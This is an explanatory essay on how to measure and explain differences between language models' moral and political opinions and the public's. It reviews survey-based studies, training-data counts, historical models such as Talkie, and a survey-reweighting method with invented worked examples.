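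This bears on the claim that models' values lie beyond those of any human society. In the preprint *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, Pourdavood (2026) put 55 World Values Survey questions to Claude Sonnet 4, five times each. On 31 of the 47 questions with enough valid answers, Claude fell outside the range of national averages from 90 countries. Asked how justifiable homosexuality is, for example, it chose 10 out of 10 every time, while the highest national average was 9.02. But an average above 9 is possible only if some people in that country also answered 10, so Claude's answer was above every national average but matched many individuals' answers.

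Some of the gaps are too wide to be explained by Claude choosing the end of the scale. On income equality, Claude answered 2, which was not the lowest option, while the national averages ranged from 4.37 to 9.37. Pourdavood also acknowledges that the questions were those on which countries disagree most, so the share of extreme answers would probably be smaller on an ordinary questionnaire. Because Claude gave exactly the same answer each time on 40 of the 47 questions, the comparison is still between one respondent whose answers barely vary and whole populations.

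An evaluator should therefore report separately whether the model's most common answer differs from the public's and how much less varied the model's answers are. A model that exaggerates a majority view differs from the public only in the second way, and the amplification factor, introduced later, measures that exaggeration. If the model takes the side that most people reject, there is a real disagreement to explain.

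### Comparing the base model with its tuned versions

If the disagreement is real, it could come from bulk training or from the developer's later tuning. The obvious way to find out is to give the same questions to a model before and after tuning. Santurkar and colleagues did this with models that are now several generations old. They took 1,498 questions from 15 Pew Research Center polls, on subjects from abortion to automation, and compared the models' answers with those of 60 groups of Americans, such as Democrats, widowed people and people over 65. The nine models came from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. Four were base models and five had been tuned with human feedback.

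Each of the 60 groups was closer to the American public as a whole than any model was. The base models came closest to people with low incomes, political moderates, Protestants and Catholics. OpenAI's tuned models came closest to liberal, well-off, educated and mostly non-religious people. These findings come from the older work that Stanford HAI summarised. The table gives agreement scores for the OpenAI base model davinci and for text-davinci-003.

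| Group | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 (tuned) |
|---|---|---|
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |

The tuned model agrees less with every group, probably because it so often puts all its probability on one answer. But its agreement fell most with the very conservative and the poor, and least with liberals. The differences between groups are small in both columns. For davinci, agreement with the richest and poorest groups differs by only 0.024.

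Santurkar and colleagues note that the groups closest to OpenAI's tuned models resemble the workers who rated answers for InstructGPT, a related model. Those workers were mostly young and college-educated, and hardly any were over 65. The researchers do not claim that the raters caused the shift, since OpenAI has not published who rated answers for the models it sells. The political leaning of the post-training data is another possible source. Tuning also does not always have this effect. AI21's tuned model stayed close to the base models, and even text-davinci-003 came closest to conservatives on religion.

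Taken at face value, the base-model result suggests that developers and their raters introduced the lean. If models leaned this way only because educated liberals write most of the internet and models repeat what they say, the base models should have resembled educated liberals most. They did so only after tuning.

This result may be misleading, however. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues show that, in these Pew surveys, the groups whose answers lie closest to an even split are people with low incomes, moderates, Protestants and Catholics. A base model that answered at random would also have come out closest to them. Santurkar and colleagues repeated their analysis with the options shuffled, but shuffling only removes a preference for a letter or a position, not a resemblance that comes from answering at random. The base-model scores are therefore weak evidence about the writers, in either direction.

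Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspect that the liberal shift after tuning could also be an artefact. This is less plausible for text-davinci-003, because a model that puts 99 per cent on one answer is not answering at random, and the main results held when the options were reordered. Based on these two papers, the tuned models' lean looks real, but the base models' lean is unknown.

### Reward models and larger models

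The lean could also come from the reward model. Developers often train one on raters' choices to score answers automatically, then adjust the chatbot to earn high scores. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Yang (2025) had seven open reward models score every possible answer to 493 of the Pew questions and turned the scores into probabilities. The models came closest to the answers of people from the American South with less formal education, and people with incomes under $30,000 also ranked high. If reward models push chatbots towards the views of educated liberals, they should have favoured that group's answers.

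The seven models ranked the groups in a fairly similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.67, so Yang's finding does not depend on one odd model. But the finding looks a lot like the base-model result and could have the same cause. If a reward model gives all the answers to a question similar scores, its probabilities will be close to an even split, and seven such models would resemble the same groups. The reward models behind commercial chatbots could also behave differently from these open ones. A more direct test would give a reward model many pairs of equally well-written answers on opposite sides of a moral question and count how often the liberal answer scores higher.

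The gap may also grow as models improve. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) asked 21 models from six developers to rate how wrong the behaviour was in 116 short scenes, and compared their ratings with those of a representative sample of Americans. On average the models judged cruelty, unfairness and restrictions on freedom more harshly than people did. They were more lenient about disloyalty, disobedience and "impure" acts such as having sex with a frozen chicken before cooking it. For almost every developer, the larger and more capable models' ratings differed more from the human ratings.

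The trend does little to separate the explanations, because it is likely under all of them. A more capable model could reason its way to better moral views, as the refinement explanation holds, but it could also copy its writers more faithfully or follow its developer's principles more closely. Kirgis calls the results preliminary, because the samples of questions and responses were small and there was only one set of human ratings to compare them with. The study also can't show which training stage is responsible. Kirgis suggests that the gap on loyalty, the widest of all, could come from tuning for honesty. In one scene, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year, and a model tuned to value candour might well see little wrong with that.

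Pourdavood has the same difficulty with Claude. Removing the survey instructions raised Claude's refusal rate from 14.9 to 44.4 per cent but hardly changed the answers it did give. Those answers must come from Claude's training, but the experiment can't show which part. Pourdavood suspects Anthropic's written principles, since a rule such as choosing the least discriminatory response will lead to the most tolerant answer on the scale whenever it applies. This is a reasonable guess, but only a comparison with Claude's base model could test it.

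### Deciding where to look for the cause

Developers seldom release the base versions of their leading commercial models, so an evaluator will usually have to study an open model and be cautious about applying the result to other models. The evaluator should also check that a "base" model has not been tuned. Santurkar and colleagues warn that j1-grande, which they counted as a base model, may have had some tuning.

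Base models handle multiple-choice questions badly, so it makes more sense to give them text to continue, such as the first lines of an article about smacking. The evaluator can collect a few hundred continuations each from the base model and the tuned version, using the same openings, and have a judge model record which side each one takes. The test also needs a control question on which almost all writers agree, such as whether slavery is wrong. If the base model's continuations split evenly on slavery, the method is not picking up opinions, and an even split on smacking would not be evidence of divided opinion.

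Suppose the control works and, as in the earlier example, 35 per cent of the public and 90 per cent of the tuned model's answers reject smacking, a divergence of 55 points. If the base model rejects smacking in 55 per cent of its continuations, 20 of those points were there before tuning, and the evaluator has to explain both the writers' 20 points and the developer's 35. If the base model rejects it in 38 per cent of 200 continuations, the 3-point gap from the public is well within the margin of error of about 7 points, and the evaluator has found no divergence in the base model.

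Bulk text alone cannot explain a divergence that is absent from the base model. The people who wrote that text may still have contributed to it, because tuning can bring out views that the base model learned but seldom expressed. For example, training a model to sound like a patient, well-informed professional may also train it to express the opinions that such professionals put in writing. But in that case the developer chose which writers the model should sound like, so the evaluator has to examine the example answers, the raters and the written principles before attributing the divergence to who writes online or what they know.

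## Who writes the training text, and how closely models follow it

If a base model's moral views differ from the public's before any tuning, the evaluator should look at the pretraining text. The skew explanation then assumes that the people who wrote the text hold different views from the public and that the model takes on their views, and either assumption could be false.

### Building a writer profile

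To build a writer profile, the evaluator lists the sources of the training text and the share each one supplies, then finds out who writes in each source. Wikipedia is a good place to start, because developers use it to train language models and volunteers write most of it, as Pew Research Center (2026) notes. Women made up 14 per cent of its editors worldwide in what was then the Wikimedia Foundation's latest survey, according to Wiki Education's *Wikipedia is missing people and perspectives* (2025). This figure counts editors, so the evaluator still needs to find the share of the text that women wrote.

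A site's membership can differ greatly from the mix of people who write its text. In 2019, a Pew study of Twitter (now X) found that the most active tenth of adult American users wrote 80 per cent of those users' tweets. Suppose a forum has 1,000 members, 400 of them women, and the 100 busiest members write 80 per cent of the text. If only 20 of the busiest members are women, those 20 write about 16 per cent of the text. The other 380 women are 42 per cent of the remaining 900 members, who write the last fifth of the text, so they add about 8 per cent. Women are then 40 per cent of the members but write only about 24 per cent of the text. An evaluator who relied on a survey of members would greatly overestimate women's share of the text.

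The language of a text is an even rougher guide to who wrote it. Much of Common Crawl is in English, but people in Lagos and Manila write in English too.

Developers also filter out spam and text they consider poor before training, which can change whose writing a model learns from. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan and colleagues applied the kind of filter OpenAI had used for GPT-3 to articles from American high-school newspapers. The filter gave higher scores to articles from larger schools in richer, better-educated and urban areas, and its scores did not track factual accuracy or literary acclaim. *AboutMe* (Lucy and colleagues, 2024) tested ten filters on websites whose owners had described themselves. Some of the quality filters selected mainly by topic, and filters meant to detect English missed English text from some parts of the world.

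Several features of the text could counteract a progressive skew. For example, most Wikipedia editors are men, and American men are on average somewhat more conservative than American women. But sex alone is a poor guide to a site's politics. When Pew surveyed Americans who got news on Reddit in 2016, about seven in ten were men, yet 47 per cent of the group called themselves liberal and only 13 per cent conservative. Those figures are a decade old, but a profile of the writers still has to combine several traits, because young, educated men who use Reddit may hold quite different views from men in general.

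Older books may be another conservative influence. *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (Feng et al., 2023) found that Google's early BERT models were more socially conservative than OpenAI's GPT models. The paper suggests this might be because BERT relied more on books, since modern web text tends to be more liberal than older books.

Training text can also contain open hostility towards minorities. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes small models trained only on Polish text from before 1918. When the researchers gave the smaller of two models a period phrase meaning "The Jewish question in Galicia", it continued with a stock figure of the time, the Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The larger model invented alarming population statistics. But the larger model continued a neutral opening, "We are informed from Warsaw that", with a birth notice that mentioned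 no ethnic group. These are single samples, but they suggest that a model can learn hostile views from its text and seldom express them unless the prompt raises the subject. An evaluator who counts hostile documents may therefore overestimate their effect on the model's ordinary answers.

### Whether selection would tilt the text whoever is right

Demographic data can also miss a skew, because people of the same age, sex and education differ in how much they write about politics. Byrne Hobart argues in Capital Gains' *LLMs Will Probably Lean Left Regardless of Who's Right* that this kind of selection would tilt models left even if conservatives were correct.

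He begins with careers, imagining a student with a gift for tax who could become a tax lawyer or a journalist covering tax avoidance by the rich. Someone with a conservative outlook, who wants children and a house in the suburbs, will probably choose the law and add little to the training text beyond some technical notes, while the journalist will add years of articles on who pays too little. Journalists also read more journalism than other people, so someone who covers foreign policy picks up the assumptions of colleagues who cover domestic politics. Journalists' opinions come to seem more consistent with the facts than they are.

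Hobart argues that progressives' advantage in verbal intelligence is much too small to explain how heavily they outnumber conservatives in the occupations that shape opinion. He cites a difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation in the General Social Survey, a long-running American poll, and compares it to the difference between scores of 1030 and 1075 on the SAT, a college entrance test.

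He also argues that people who want a change write more than people who want to keep what exists, because they have to explain what the change would look like and why it would work, while the others don't have to describe what is already there. Forty years ago, a very large majority of Americans were content without same-sex marriage and had no reason to write about it, while its supporters had to make a case for it. Opponents began writing only when there was something to oppose, and even then they addressed the question as supporters had framed it.

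An invented example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose 10 people in 100 want a law changed and write five pages each, while the other 90 write a tenth of a page each. The reformers produce 50 pages and everyone else produces 9, so support for the change is about 85 per cent in the text but 10 per cent among the people. If the two groups are identical in age, sex, education and religion, an evaluator who weighted only by those traits would predict no skew.

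The argument has limits, some of which Hobart concedes. Economists have given conservatives a large literature on markets and incentives, and the traditions of English common law, the Talmud and Catholic doctrine preserve old rules through constant writing about new cases. He replies that much of what conservatives value, such as a parent's example or a pastor's judgment, never becomes text.

A bigger difficulty is that the left is not always the side seeking change. Between 1973, when the US Supreme Court recognised a constitutional right to abortion, and 2022, when it withdrew that right, opponents of abortion wanted the law changed. If wanting change makes people write, right-leaning text should be especially plentiful on that subject. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence of this, reporting that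 right-leaning documents discussed abortion law a lot. But they also discussed gun laws a lot, and on that subject conservatives were often defending rights they already had. People evidently also write at length when they feel that something they value is under threat.

Despite these limits, Hobart's argument gives an evaluator a practical reason to count the opinions in the text directly, as Ceron and colleagues did.

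### Counting the opinions in the text

Ceron and colleagues studied OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, three models whose developers published the training text. They chose models whose collections of text did not overlap, so that a skew in one collection could not account for all the results. The collections were too large to process in full on a research budget, so the researchers drew random samples of up to 500,000 documents, leaving out code, mathematics and non-English text. They took almost all of one smaller collection used for tuning.

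Two language models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B, then classified every document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. If only one model labeled a document neutral, the document got the other model's label. If one labeled it left-leaning and the other right-leaning, it got Gemma's label. The neutral label covered both documents with no political content and political documents without a clear lean.

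The last column of the table gives the left-leaning share of all documents with a leaning. In Dolma 3, for example, the ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents is 1.77 to 1, so the share is 1.77 ÷ 2.77, or 64 per cent.

| Text | Used for | Left | Right | Ratio | Left share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, bulk training | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 | 64% |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, end of bulk training | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 | 62% |
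| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, bulk training | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 | 69% |
| The Pile | Pythia, bulk training | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 | 72% |
| Example answers | OLMo 3, tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 | 86% |
| Preference data | OLMo 3, tuning | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 | 82% |

American voters have divided almost evenly in recent presidential elections, so a 64 per cent left-leaning share probably reflects a difference between the text and the American public. The difference is moderate, though, and more than a third of the political documents in Dolma 3 lean right. A model that repeated the views in this text in proportion would often give conservative answers. If a model nearly always gives liberal answers, something has amplified the text's liberal majority.

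In these collections, more filtering did not go with more left-leaning text, which is also evidence against quality filters being the main source of the skew. Dolmino 3, the more heavily filtered of the two OLMo collections, has the lowest ratio. The Pile and RefinedWeb, which Ceron and colleagues describe as the least curated, have higher ratios. Filters may still favour educated, urban writers, as Gururangan and colleagues found.

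Errors in the classification probably make the text look more balanced than it is. The researchers tested their classifier on 2,923 American news articles that people had already labelled. It found 75 per cent of the right-leaning articles but only 59 per cent of the left-leaning ones, usually because it took left-leaning articles to be neutral. On 145 documents from the training text itself, it found 89 and 81 per cent. A language model with a liberal lean of its own might well make this mistake, since liberal articles would look ordinary to it. (The instructions could have caused some errors in the other direction. They gave "estate tax" as an example of left-leaning language, although it is also the tax's official name.)

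Mislabelled neutral documents are a further source of uncertainty. The classifier assigned a political leaning to 14 per cent of the neutral news articles in the test. The rate must be far lower for ordinary web pages, because only 6 per cent of Dolma 3 was assigned any leaning. But if the classifier mislabelled even 1 per cent of neutral pages, they would make up about a sixth of the documents it labelled political.

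As a check, Ceron and colleagues looked at the web addresses of documents from well-known news outlets. Left-leaning outlets supplied between 80 and 86 per cent of the documents they could match in Dolma 3, Dolmino 3 and RefinedWeb. The estimate covers only documents that the classifier had already labelled with a leaning, although they call it classifier-free. Their list also had 74 outlets on the left and only 20 on the right, so 79 per cent of the documents would have come from the left even if every outlet had supplied the same number. The check shows that there is more news text from left-leaning outlets, but not how far the other documents, the great majority, lean the same way.

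The count has two more limits for studying moral views. It gives a book and a short blog post the same weight, whereas a writer profile should weight text by length. It also treats everything without a clear political lean as neutral. Someone giving advice on getting toddlers to sleep may take for granted that nobody smacks them, and a model could learn that assumption from thousands of such pages even if the count treats them all as neutral.

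The ratios in the tuning data are much higher, but the writer profile does little to explain them. Some common topics in those documents have keywords such as "assistant", "request", "harmful", "stereotypes" and "respect", which suggest answers in which a chatbot declines to generalise about a group. Such text reflects what developers want from a chatbot more than what any section of the public thinks. The preference data is even harder to interpret, because a model learns from it by comparing a better answer with a worse one, and the effect depends on which of the two leans left.

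### Whether the models' opinions match the text

A model trained on skewed text may not share the text's opinions. To compare the two, Ceron and colleagues used GPT-5.4 mini to classify the stance of the political documents on eight policy issues. Each issue's score is the number of documents in favour minus the number against, divided by the sum of the two. In the Pile, 2,697 documents supported what the researchers call a liberal society (civil rights, protection of minorities, equality between the sexes and gay rights) and 887 opposed it, which gives a score of (2,697 − 887) ÷ 3,584, or 0.51 on a scale from −1 to 1.

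The skew varies a lot by issue. This table, calculated from the published counts, shows what share of the documents with a stance took the left-leaning side.

| Issue | The Pile | RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| More environmental protection | 77% | 79% |
| A liberal society | 75% | 76% |
| Against cuts in public spending | 73% | 71% |
| Against freer markets | 73% | 74% |
| More social welfare | 68% | 68% |
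| International cooperation | 59% | 61% |
| Against tougher law and order | 58% | 57% |
| Against limits on immigration | 54% | 54% |

The researchers then tested the models on 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, such as a proposal for free childcare on at least three days a week. They worded each statement six ways, paired each wording with 12 sets of instructions, and collected 30 answers for each combination, for a total of 2,160 answers per statement. This protects the results well against the wording effects described earlier.

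The models' scores on the eight issues correlated strongly with those of their training text, with an average correlation of 0.88 across seven pairings of model and text. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of scores lie on a straight line. OLMo 3's base model had correlations of 0.92 and 0.91 with its two bulk collections, and its tuned versions had correlations of 0.93 to 0.96 with their tuning data. Falcon 2's correlation was 0.88. Pythia's was 0.66, which was not statistically significant, partly because Pythia gave so many unusable answers. Five of the seven pairings involve versions of OLMo 3, so the average depends heavily on that family.

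Each correlation also rests on only eight points. Falcon 2's true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between 0.46 and 0.98.

The way the researchers scored the issues creates a more serious problem. Four of the eight are policies the left supports, such as more welfare, and four are policies the right supports, such as freer markets. Left-leaning texts and left-leaning models will both tend to score above zero on the first four and below zero on the others, wherever the models got their views. By the published counts, a model that took the left-leaning side with equal strength on all eight issues would have scores that correlate at 0.90 with the Pile's and 0.91 with RefinedWeb's. Falcon 2's actual correlation with RefinedWeb is slightly below 0.91.

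The high correlations therefore show little more than that both the texts and the models lean left. They are weak evidence that a model leans furthest left on the issues where its own text does. The four bulk collections also have an average correlation of 0.96 with one another, so a model would match text it was never trained on almost as well as its own. An evaluator could avoid the first problem by scoring every issue so that higher numbers mean further left, then checking whether the model's strongest leanings are on the same issues as the text's. Most of the texts and models take a weak stance on law and order, which suggests that their strongest leanings might partly match.

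The study does help answer whether base models lean at all, which the older comparisons left open. OLMo 3's base model leaned the same way as its tuned versions on the eight issues, but its lean was weaker, and on two issues it was not statistically distinguishable from neutral. If this holds for other models, tuning strengthened a lean that bulk training had already produced.

### Changing the text and watching the model

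Ceron and colleagues say that their correlations do not establish cause. Researchers can establish cause by experiment if they train copies of one model on different text and compare the results. In the 2023 work mentioned above, Feng and colleagues continued the training of two older models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning collections of news articles and Reddit posts. On the Political Compass Test, the models generally moved towards the politics of the new text, but most of the shifts were small.

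In *CommunityLM* (2022), Jiang and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-2 on tweets by Democrats and another on tweets by Republicans. They then compared the copies' attitudes to public figures and social groups with each party's answers in a national survey. The copies largely reproduced the differences between the parties. Because both began as the same model, the tweets must have caused the differences between the copies.

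Ceron and colleagues summarise several more recent studies that support this, in which researchers could make models slightly less left-leaning by tuning them towards particular political opinions. State-controlled news in the training text can also shift models' views, which is relevant to the comparison across languages.

All these experiments show that text can move a model's opinions, but they add the text at the end of training, when it may have more influence than it would have among billions of other pages. To learn how much the bulk of the training text matters, researchers would have to train a model from the beginning on different text, which is expensive. Historical models come close to this, because their developers leave out everything written after a certain date.

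The best-known model trained on historical text is Talkie. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes its training data as 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court decisions from before 1931. In The Economist's survey of models, as quoted by Why Evolution Is True, Talkie's answers rate God as extremely important and describe it as "very proud to be a citizen of Great Britain". They also express a stronger belief in law and order than those of any current leading model in the survey.

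Some text from after Talkie's cutoff date got into its training data, including information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Tuning also added modern influence, because Levine and colleagues used one version of Claude to judge Talkie's answers and another to hold practice conversations with it. Both problems should make Talkie's opinions more modern, so they can't explain why it sounds old-fashioned. Their effect also seems limited. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) measured how well several models predict text from before and after their cutoff dates. Talkie's base model did 41 per cent worse on later text, and Meta's Llama 3.1 did 42 per cent worse on text from after its 2023 cutoff.

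*Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) compared Talkie's moral judgments with those of GPT-5.5. The researchers turned 12 questions from old American opinion polls into unfinished sentences and had each model complete every sentence 25 times with a one-word judgment and a short reason. The two models gave opposing judgments on 10 of the 12. The answers that the researchers chose to represent Talkie described the death penalty for murder as justifiable and interracial marriages as unsuccessful, because "differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage". They also supported smacking a misbehaving child on the ground that this stops him from doing worse, though Talkie's repeated answers to that question were divided.

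The figure of 10 out of 12 exaggerates the general difference between the models. Yakura and colleagues wanted contested topics for an experiment on how people today see the past. They took four of the 12 questions from a list they had ranked by how much public opinion had changed, which favours topics on which an old model and a new one will disagree. GPT-5.5 also avoided taking sides in 94 of 300 initial answers, so the researchers restricted it to two options. Like the forced choices discussed earlier, this can make a model look more opinionated than it is in ordinary use.

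GPT-5.5 differs from Talkie in much more than the date of its training text. It is more capable, and OpenAI has tuned it heavily. Levine and colleagues also built a model that makes a better comparison, a "modern twin" with the same design as Talkie and the same amount of computation, but trained on text from the modern web. They compared the two on language, arithmetic and general knowledge. The twin is also available for other controlled comparisons, according to talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*. An evaluator could give both base models the opening lines of articles on smacking or divorce and count how many continuations support each side. Any consistent difference would have to come from the training text.

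Even a clean result would not show that Talkie thinks as people did in 1930. *Chronologic* (2026), which introduces a test of how well models represent the past, warns that the written record is a biased sample of past behaviour. Yakura and colleagues compared Talkie with Gallup polls on eight of their questions, and it sided with the majority on five. Coin tosses would do at least that well 36 per cent of the time. The polls date from the mid-1930s to 1969, so some of the disagreement may reflect changes in opinion after Talkie's text ends. But the writers of the 1920s may also have differed from the public of their day, as online writers may now. If so, Hobart's argument implies that where Talkie departs from the majority, it should usually side with the reformers of the time.

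Pure skew and inherited refinement both predict Talkie's views. Its training text lacks the opinions of later writers and also the evidence and arguments they had, including several decades of research on how smacking affects children. Talkie's views fit less well with own refinement. The case against racial barriers to marriage was available long before 1931, and Massachusetts repealed its ban on mixed marriages in 1843. A model that could improve on its writers by weighing the arguments in their books had the arguments it needed here, but Talkie repeated the common prejudice. However, Talkie is small by current standards, and a more capable model might make better use of the same books. Levine and colleagues plan to train much larger models on historical text, which would allow a fairer test.

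## Predicting the divergence from who the writers are

Outsiders can't count the opinions in most commercial models' training text, because developers keep it private. But they can estimate who wrote the text, and surveys measure what different groups think. An evaluator can combine the two to forecast how far a model's answers would differ from the public's if they matched the writers' average view, then compare that forecast with the model's actual answers. This is the most direct test of the skew explanation, because the actual answers can contradict the forecast.

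### Reweighting a survey

Before seeing any of the model's answers, the evaluator writes down the questions, the population and the writer profile, with a range for any uncertain share. The evaluator then needs a survey with the same questions and a record of each respondent's education, age, religion and so on.

Pollsters give some respondents more weight than others so that the sample matches the population. Santurkar and colleagues used such weights to estimate what Americans as a whole thought about each question. The evaluator keeps the respondents' answers but changes the weights so that the sample matches the writers instead.

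For a question on which people either support a view or don't, the forecast is:

*Predicted divergence = the sum, over all groups, of (writer share − population share) × support in the group*

With only two groups, the forecast is the change in one group's share multiplied by the difference in support between the two groups. The residual is the observed divergence minus the forecast.

A profile with several traits needs groups that combine them, such as non-religious graduates under 40. In many countries graduates are less likely to be religious, so adding a forecast based on education to one based on religion would count some of the same people twice. Each added trait makes the groups smaller, and a survey of 1,000 people may include only a handful from each. Pollsters handle this with multilevel regression and poststratification, which estimates each small group's opinion partly from similar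 groups and then averages the estimates, weighting each group by its size.

Researchers have used the same arithmetic in reverse, to estimate the public's views from an unrepresentative set of writers. Cerina and Duch (2025), in *Artificially Intelligent Opinion Polling*, had a language model read social-media accounts that posted about the candidates in the 2020 US election and record each user's likely traits and vote. They then reweighted the accounts to estimate the result in each state. *Out of One, Many* (2022) corrected for the skewed mix of internet users whose writing GPT-3 was trained on by having the model answer as people drawn from a representative survey.

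### Three invented questions

Suppose graduates make up 35 per cent of a population but write 70 per cent of a model's training text. Question A asks whether same-sex couples should be allowed to adopt, question B asks whether factory farming should be illegal, and question C asks whether the law should stop employers demanding a degree for jobs that don't need one. All the figures are invented. The first five columns of numbers show percentages in favour, and the last three show percentage points.

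| Question | Graduates | Others | Public | Writers | Model | Predicted | Observed | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: adoption | 80 | 60 | 67 | 74 | 95 | +7 | +28 | +21 |
| B: factory farming | 40 | 38 | 38.7 | 39.4 | 70 | +0.7 | +31.3 | +30.6 |
| C: degrees | 30 | 50 | 43 | 36 | 60 | −7 | +17 | +24 |

On adoption, for example, 67 per cent of the public are in favour (0.35 × 80 + 0.65 × 60). The share of graduates is 35 points higher among the writers than among the public, and graduates are 20 points more supportive than other people, so the predicted divergence is 0.35 × 20, or 7 points.

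The model's answer on adoption is weak evidence of where its views came from. A model that exaggerated its writers' 74 per cent majority could easily reach 95 per cent, and anyone who thinks equal treatment is the impartial view would expect a refined model to be strongly in favour too. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, although the observed divergence is four times the one predicted from who the writers are.

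The farming question is more useful because graduates and other people hardly differ on it, so changing graduates' share of the text barely changes the forecast. Even if graduates had written every word, the forecast would be only 40 per cent, far below the model's 70. Evaluators should check this limit on every question. If the model's figure is well above the support in the most favourable group, no weighting of those groups will explain it without some exaggeration.

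The large share of graduates among the writers should have made the model less supportive than the public, but it is more supportive. This is evidence against explaining the difference by the writers' education.

Neither result proves refinement, because the profile may leave out the trait that matters. Suppose non-religious people are 30 per cent of the population and 80 per cent of the writers, and 66 per cent of them want factory farming banned, compared with 27 per cent of religious people. Support among the public is still 38.7 per cent, but predicted support among the writers is 58.2 per cent, so the predicted divergence rises from 0.7 points to 19.5. A model that exaggerated the writers' majority view could easily reach 70 per cent. The answer on degrees might also come from post-training, or from graduates who write about hiring and disagree with most other graduates.

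A real example shows that this kind of evidence can be weak. *Your AI assistant is much more optimistic about the future of AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-4 are far more optimistic than people about the creation of human-level AI. The surplus of graduates among the writers may well not explain this, because education had no significant effect on enthusiasm about the benefits of language models in the survey *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026). Men's odds of being enthusiastic were 1.28 times women's, so if half of women were enthusiastic, about 56 per cent of men would be. Men make up 50 per cent of the population and 86 per cent of the writers, but that difference would raise the predicted share of enthusiasts by only 2 percentage points.

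But regular users of language models were more likely to be enthusiastic, with 6.82 times the odds of other people. If half of the others were enthusiastic, 87 per cent of regular users would be. People who write about AI online may well resemble regular users, and raising the share of such people in the profile from 30 to 70 per cent would add 15 points to the predicted enthusiasm. This is only a rough guide, because the British survey did not ask about human-level AI. An evaluator who knew only the writers' education and sex would have found a large residual, and hardly anyone would call that residual moral refinement, especially in a product made by a company that sells AI.

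### Exaggeration and the amplification factor

A model can differ from the public in the same direction as its writers, but by much more. The amplification factor measures this across many questions. To calculate it, the evaluator multiplies each question's predicted divergence by its observed divergence, adds up the products and divides the total by the sum of the squared predictions. A factor of 1 means the observed divergences are, on the whole, about as large as predicted, and a factor of 3 means they are about three times as large.

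The factor can mislead if the evaluator reports it alone. For the three invented questions, the forecasts were wrong by between 21 and 31 points, but the factor is (7 × 28 + 0.7 × 31.3 − 7 × 17) ÷ (7² + 0.7² + 7²), or 1.00, which looks like a perfect match. This happens because the large positive result on adoption and the result in the wrong direction on degrees cancel out.

Adding a constant lean improves the prediction. In the example, a constant of 25 points plus 0.82 times the predicted divergence comes within 6 points of every observed divergence. Three questions are far too few to fit two numbers, but the same pattern over a hundred questions would suggest that the model's views reflect differences between its writers and the public, and also a general lean from another source. The constant can be read as a lean only if a higher figure stands for the more liberal answer on every question.

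Tuned models also tend to give much less varied answers than people do, and multiplying the predicted divergence doesn't account for this. If 70 per cent of both the writers and the public supported a view and the model supported it 95 per cent of the time, the predicted divergence would be zero and the residual would be 25 points, even though neither skew nor refinement was involved.

Santurkar and colleagues simulated this tendency with temperature scaling, which raises the odds of each answer to a power and so makes popular answers more popular. A power of about 2.8 turns the writers' 74 per cent on adoption into the model's 95. The same power would turn the writers' 39.4 per cent on factory farming into 23 and their 36 per cent on degrees into 17, but the model's figures were 70 and 60. So exaggerating the majority view among writers with this profile explains the adoption answer but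 makes the other two harder to explain. Evaluators should therefore look hardest at questions on which the model takes the side that most of its writers are forecast to reject.

Exaggeration also makes small skews matter. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu, Santosh and colleagues, 2025) uses survey data that include a Supreme Court case from the pandemic about whether states could ban religious gatherings. The Court's decision against New York's limits was supported by 77.4 per cent of Republicans and 29 per cent of Democrats. An even mix of the two would support it by 53 to 47. If Democrats supplied 64 per cent of the text, the left-leaning share that Ceron and colleagues found in Dolma 3, support would fall to 46 per cent. The predicted divergence is only 7 points, on a question that splits the parties by 48, but it is enough to turn the majority against the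 decision. A model that always gave its writers' majority view would then oppose the decision every time.

Most predicted divergences will be small, because people in the same demographic group disagree a great deal. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) reports that guessing people's answers to the General Social Survey from their demographic traits was right 58.9 per cent of the time, and that a statistical model raised this only to 62.2 per cent. If writers and the public differ only in such traits, their average opinions will often be close, so large divergences usually need a further explanation, such as exaggeration.

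### Amplification that looks like insight

If models' views move further from the public's as the models become more capable, people may conclude that intelligence leads to those views. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) compared models with German parties using the Wahl-O-Mat, an official online quiz for voters. It found that the bias towards left-leaning parties was strongest in larger models. *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (2025) measured how favourably models judged text about named politicians and also found stronger biases in larger models.

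Like the trend Kirgis found in moral ratings, these results could reflect either insight or amplification. Questions like the one on degrees could help distinguish the two. If larger models exaggerate more, they should be more liberal than small ones on adoption and less likely to support restricting degree requirements. If larger models reason better, and impartiality does favour restricting those requirements, they should be more likely to support restricting them. An evaluator could put both questions to several sizes of one model family, preferably base models, so that differences in tuning don't affect the result.

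A residual can also be an error. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) examined which language a medical language model associated with each demographic group of patients, and compared these associations with those in its training text. The model and the text conflicted in 65.6 per cent of the findings, and in 80 per cent of those about Black patients. The audit treats these conflicts as bias that the model added. A model can evidently become less accurate when it departs from what its writers wrote, so an evaluator shouldn't count every departure as an improvement.

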